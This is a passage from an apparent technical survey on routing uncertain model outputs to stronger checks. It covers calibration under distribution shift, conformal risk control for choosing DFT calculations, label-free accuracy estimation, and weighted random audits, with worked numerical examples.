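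Single corruptions also made the ranking worse. On a scale where random escalation scores 0 and ideal escalation scores 1, the gate's score fell from 0.69 on clean images to about 0.35 on noisy ones. The large network could still have helped under mild noise, where it was 84% accurate and the small one was 67% accurate. On CIFAR-100 with severe noise, both networks were less than 10% accurate, so no gate could have made the system accurate.

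Drift can also increase the number of escalations. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) studies a detector of tampered entries in a network of linked records. A threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate entries flagged up to 13.2% after simulated drift. *False Floors* (2026) held a router's AUROC at 0.80 and changed only the shape of the score distribution, and the router went from reducing harm to increasing it.

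### Calibration under shift

Calibration on old data does not ensure calibration on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts a language model's confidence using agreement among its answers. One version, based on token probabilities, was well calibrated on familiar data but had a larger calibration error than the unadjusted probabilities when moved between mathematics datasets. Another version, which learns its first step from data, transferred better. Across languages, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the unadjusted probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg list calibration under shift among the field's open problems.

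*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) suggests that moderate shifts may mainly distort calibration, which recalibration can fix, while severe shifts can damage the ranking and require retraining. A developer can measure the size of a shift without labels by comparing each input feature's distribution from one period to the next. But a large shift, like a novel input, does not necessarily cause errors.

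A change that seems small to a person can also make a ranking worse. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a small classifier used a language model's internal features to predict whether the model had judged a program correctly. For Qwen3-Coder, the classifier's AUROC was 0.76 on familiar programming languages and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Methods that used only features with a causal effect on the model's verdict fell only to 0.73. For gpt-oss, the AUROC of every trained method fell by 0.07 to 0.12.

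Someone can also distort a signal on purpose. Rabanser shows that an operator can train a model to give low confidence on chosen inputs while its accuracy stays high, for example to deny service to certain people. The proposed defence compares confidence with accuracy on labelled reference data, so those data must include the affected kinds of input.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss from unescalated answers below a target. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to choose between a fast surrogate and a DFT calculation. The data contain many molecules, each in several geometries, and the choice is made separately for each geometry.

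Three small networks were first trained to predict the surrogate's error from 350 numbers that describe a geometry, such as counts of elements and distances between atoms. Their average prediction is the selection signal. It combines the error in energy, the average error in the forces, and the largest error in the force on any one atom. The gate sends a geometry to DFT if the signal exceeds a threshold λ.

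The researchers then chose λ using a separate set of n molecules with known DFT results. The loss of molecule i is the total error of the geometries that the gate would not send to DFT, with a cap at B:

L_i(λ) = min(B, total error of the kept geometries of molecule i).

Raising λ keeps more of the surrogate's predictions, so the loss can only rise or stay the same. The rule takes the largest λ for which

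[L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the target.

Suppose there are 99 calibration molecules, the cap is 1 and the target is 0.1. The inequality becomes (total + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so the total calibration loss can be at most 9.

| Threshold | Total loss of 99 molecules | (Total + 1)/100 | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.050 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 0.096 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 9.5 | 0.105 | No |

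The developer chooses 0.3. At 0.4, the average loss on the 99 molecules is also below 0.1 (9.5/99 ≈ 0.096), but the margin is too small to allow for the loss on a new molecule.

The proof starts with the case where the new molecule's loss is also known. The largest threshold that keeps the average loss of all 100 molecules at or below 0.1 does not depend on which of them is new. If each is equally likely to be the new one, the new molecule's expected loss at this threshold is at most 0.1. In practice its loss is unknown, so the inequality uses the largest possible value, 1. This gives the same threshold or a lower one, and lowering the threshold cannot increase the loss.

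The guarantee does not depend on the signal's quality, but with a poor signal the system has to send more geometries to DFT to meet the target. If the signal is random, leaving 30% of the error requires sending about 70% of the geometries.

### Eight comparisons with committees

Ryu and colleagues tested the method on eight combinations of three datasets and three surrogates. They set ε to a fraction α of the average loss per molecule without DFT, and compared five signals using the same calibration rule. Two of the signals came from a committee, an ensemble of the three surrogates. One was the surrogates' disagreement, and the other was the error predicted from that disagreement by a trained network. The middle column below gives results for α = 0.3. The last column gives each signal's share of the oracle's saving over random choice, averaged over targets from 0.05 to 0.5.

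| Signal | Geometries sent to DFT | Share of the oracle's saving |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.6% | 0 |
| Committee with trained network | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Committee disagreement | 61.9% | 0.50 |
| Predicted error from geometry | 57.8% | 0.81 |
| Oracle | 54.4% | 1 |

The geometry signal needs one surrogate run per geometry, while the committees need three. Part of its advantage over the trained committee arises because it leaves 28.9% of the total error, compared with 25.1% for the committee. When Ryu and colleagues compared the signals at equal remaining error, the geometry signal saved DFT calculations on 3.0% of the geometries relative to plain disagreement and 4.0% relative to the trained committee.

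The geometry signal's advantage over the committees was largest on the COMP6 dataset, where it achieved 82% to 89% of the oracle's saving and the committees achieved 14% to 27%. The reference DFT method for COMP6 differed from the ones used to train the surrogates, so the surrogates shared errors that their disagreement could not reveal. On the dataset whose reference was closest to the surrogates' training data, the trained committee did slightly better than the geometry signal. That dataset also had larger molecules, so the choice of reference may not be the only cause of the difference.

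In one combination, the trained committee did worse than random choice. For every α up to 0.25, it sent all the geometries to DFT, which satisfied the guarantee but saved no DFT calculations.

### What the guarantee requires

Each molecule is equally likely to be the new one if the molecules are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. Ryu and colleagues ensured this by dividing each dataset at random. A chemist who calibrates on one family of molecules and then screens another has no such assurance. Srivastava and Kassetty deliberately broke exchangeability by splitting their data by molecular scaffold. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) similarly warns that a threshold that found 97.4% of damaged crops in Kenyan validation images may find a different share in another country,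 so the developer should check it on local data.

The guarantee also needs labels in advance. COMP6 has 36,000 geometries, and the researchers used 21,600 of them to fit the signal and calibrate the threshold. In these tests, the gate avoided an average of 42% of later DFT calculations. At that rate, it would have to screen about 51,000 more geometries to avoid as many calculations as 21,600 new labels require. The method therefore suits repeated screening of similar molecules, or cases where the labels already exist.

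Small calibration sets make the rule very conservative. With 100 molecules and α = 0.3, the rule using the geometry signal sent 74.6% of geometries to DFT, and with five molecules it sent all of them. Leaving out the added B would send fewer geometries to DFT, but the loss then exceeded the target in about 52% of calibration draws. With B included and only ten molecules, the loss exceeded the target in 0.9% of draws.

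The target limits the expected loss over possible calibration and test sets, so the loss in a single draw can exceed it. In one draw, the loss was 1.33 times the target. The caps also hide extreme errors. In one combination, capping the errors of at most 0.16% of geometries removed 97% of the total error before the calibration rule counted it. A user who cannot tolerate a rare, very large error needs a different loss.

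A gate can also meet its target and still make a later decision worse. Suppose the surrogate overestimates the energies of two geometries of the same molecule by 0.10 eV each. The difference between them is exactly right, but it becomes wrong by 0.10 eV if the system replaces only one energy with a DFT value. Ryu and colleagues found this kind of cancellation on COMP6. With α = 0.3, the system picked each molecule's lowest-energy geometry less reliably than the surrogate alone, although the total error had fallen. They therefore recommend calibrating directly on the result the user needs, such as the energy difference.

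### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

If the new inputs may differ from the calibration data, a developer can try to estimate the model's accuracy on them without labels. The estimate could show that the gate needs checking, but it does not identify which answers are wrong.

One method trains the same network twice with different random choices and measures how often the two copies disagree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that this rate closely matches the error rate on data like the training data. The match holds if the copies' votes are calibrated. For example, suppose that on a group of similar inputs, 80% of training runs predict class A and 20% predict B, and that A is right for 80% of the inputs and B for 20%. A random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two random runs disagree with probability 2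 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32. But the match fails if the runs share an error. The votes must therefore be calibrated on the new data, and those of networks calibrated on old data often are not.

Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates a model's accuracy on new data from how often pairs of models agree. For many shifts, the agreement between pairs on new data is a linear function of their agreement on familiar data, usually after a transformation that stretches values near 0 and 1. The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line. Ignoring the transformation, suppose agreement on the new data equals 0.8 times agreement on the familiar data, plus 0.05. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would then have an estimated accuracy of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 77% on the new data. The developer needs labels only for the familiar data, but has to run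 several models.

Average thresholded confidence needs only one model. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold t on labelled validation data so that

share of inputs with confidence below t = share of wrong answers.

Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold t so that the share of validation inputs below it equals the model's error rate on those inputs. They then use the share of new inputs below t as the estimated error rate. For example, if the model gets 100 of 1,000 validation inputs wrong and 100 inputs have confidence below 0.62, t is 0.62. If 2,300 of 10,000 new inputs fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 23%. The estimate is correct if the number of new inputs below t equals the number the model gets wrong, even if they are not the same inputs. In their tests, the estimates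 were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) extends the method by combining the predictions of two models before applying the threshold.

A shift that makes a model more confident while its accuracy falls would make this method unreliable. Mitra and colleagues' degraded image sequences may be an example, because more images passed the confidence threshold as accuracy fell.

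In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimation methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' estimated and actual accuracies. The table shows the results for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Difference from training data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement-on-the-line |
|---|---|---|---|
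| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| iWildCam | New locations of wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.392 | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | Only female patients with disease | 0.052 | −0.530 |

Both methods worked well on artificial corruptions but much less well on several natural shifts. In CelebA, most blond people in the training photographs are women, so the models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. When Yu and colleagues tested subgroups without such a misleading association, the methods did not fail in this way. The CelebA test set has only 180 images, so chance affects how the models rank on it. Chance is a less likely explanation for the failure on CheXpert.

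These correlations measure whether a method can pick the best of several models for a new dataset. A developer who monitors one model needs the estimate itself to be accurate, and a rank correlation does not test that.

### Why no method works for every shift

Different changes in the world can produce the same unlabelled data. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case without an assumption about the shift or the classifier.

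Suppose half the patients in the validation data have a disease. A mark appears on the scans of 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the model predicts disease exactly when the mark is present. The model misses 10% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy ones, so its error rate is 20%.

At a new hospital, 84% of scans have the mark. Two common assumptions lead to different error rates:

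- Under covariate shift, the chance of disease given the scan is unchanged. In the validation data, 75% of patients with the mark were sick, as were 12.5% of those without it. The error rate is therefore 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 23%.
- Under label shift, the disease has become more or less common, but sick and healthy patients' scans look the same as before. For 84% of scans to have the mark, 90% of the patients must be sick. The error rate is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 12%.

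Both cases have the same model, confidence values and unlabelled scans, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both. A million more unlabelled scans would make the 84% more precise but would not show which assumption is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about prediction sets. Guarantees for them are possible under covariate shift, under label shift, or with a known limit on how far the data can move, but not under an unrestricted shift.

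Another response is to let a learning algorithm reject the test data if it cannot certify that its accuracy will carry over. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) continues a line of theory that takes this approach, in which the algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled test data. The option to reject avoids an unfounded guarantee, but the approach still relies on assumptions about the labels.

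### What escalation reveals

Escalation produces some labels. If the second step is an exact solver or a reliable expert, its answer shows whether the first answer was right. If the second step is a larger model, disagreement shows only that at least one answer is wrong, and agreement does not prove that both are right.

Even with a perfect second step, these labels cover only the inputs that the gate selected. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem in data labelled by AI, where people commonly check only the flagged records and so miss errors in the rest. With a gate, the missed errors reach the user. The developer can look for them by also sending the second step a small random sample of the inputs the gate did not select.

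Suppose a system handles 10,000 inputs, escalates 2,000 and audits a random 5% of the other 8,000. Each audited input represents 20 of those 8,000, because 1/0.05 = 20.

| Group | Inputs | Checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Kept | 8,000 | 400 | 12 | 20 | 240 |

The first model's weighted error rate is an estimated 840/10,000, or 8.4%. An unweighted average over the checked inputs would overstate it as 612/2,400, or 25.5%, because the gate selected difficult inputs. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that this bias can lead a developer to choose the worse of two systems, however many audits they run. The gate missed about 240 of the 840 errors, or 29%, based on the same weighting.

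The estimate of 240 errors is based on only twelve found in the audit, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 120 to 420. If the audit had found no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. After n checks without an error, the "rule of three" gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n on the error rate. For 400 checks, this is 0.75%, or up to 60 errors among the 8,000 kept answers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without an error.

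The audit probability can vary between inputs, as long as the system records it. Suppose the developer checks a tenth of the 2,000 kept inputs closest to the threshold and a thirtieth of the other 6,000. This again takes 400 checks, but the weights are now 10 and 30. Nine errors found near the threshold and three elsewhere give an estimate of 9 × 10 + 3 × 30 = 180 errors. This method is called importance weighting, or inverse-probability weighting. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves for a related design that bad predictions can increase the number of labels needed but cannot bias the estimate. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) notes that every type of input must have some chance of being audited. If the developer never audits the most confident answers, the estimate will miss any errors among them, whatever weights are used.

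The audited inputs must also come from the data the system now receives. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested detectors for cases where models agree on a wrong answer. With one type of model, a detector trained on labels from the target data had an AUROC of 0.824. A detector trained on labels from other datasets had an AUROC of 0.641, lower than the 0.705 of a signal that used no labels.

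### Audits in use

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. A model scores items whose quality simpler models could not settle. It passes those with low scores and sends the rest to human reviewers, who also check a random sample of the passed items. The miss rate is the weighted number of bad items found among the passed ones, divided by the weighted number found overall, as in the 240/840 example above. The new model passed 42% of these uncertain items, compared with 20% for the previous one, and the estimated miss rate fell slightly, to 13.2%.

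Gao and colleagues warn against retraining on the collected labels as if they were a random sample. Most of the labels come from items that the old model flagged as suspicious, so the new model could miss the same errors as the old one. Their system therefore records whether each label came from escalation or an audit, and the probability that the item was selected that way.

An audit can also set the threshold for a fixed batch of inputs. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) draws a random sample from the batch itself and calculates an upper confidence limit on the error at each threshold. Suppose at most 5% of the final answers may be wrong, and the developer checks 500 random inputs. If the gate would keep every answer with uncertainty below 0.3, and 15 of the 500 are both kept and wrong, the estimated error rate is 3% and the 95% upper limit is about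 4.3%. If raising the threshold to 0.4 increases the count to 20, the limit is 5.4%, which is too high. This method requires new labels for each batch, but it does not assume that the batch resembles earlier data, because the only randomness in the guarantee comes from the developer's own sampling.

In a continuous stream, the threshold can change after each error that an audit finds. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, check every decision with confidence below a threshold τ and a random fraction γ of the others. If a check finds an error, the threshold becomes

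τ + η(1 − π − α)/π,

where π is the probability of that check (1 below the threshold and γ above it), α is the target share of errors to miss, and η is the step size. If a check finds no error, the threshold stays the same.

For α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.001, and each error found by a random check above it raises the threshold by 0.17. These changes cancel out when the system finds 170 errors below the threshold for each one it finds above. Each error found above represents about 20 errors, of which the random checks miss 19. The system therefore misses 19 of every 190 errors, which is exactly 10%.

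The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that changes in response to earlier checks, provided that each check is correct. After an expected N errors, the expected number missed, as a share of N, differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/N. With the values above, this bound is 120/N, so it takes 12,000 expected errors to guarantee that the difference is at most one percentage point. The bound therefore gives almost no protection to a system that rarely makes errors. The method controls the share of errors missed, not their number, so if a shift triples the model's errors, a system that still misses 10% of them will miss three times as many.
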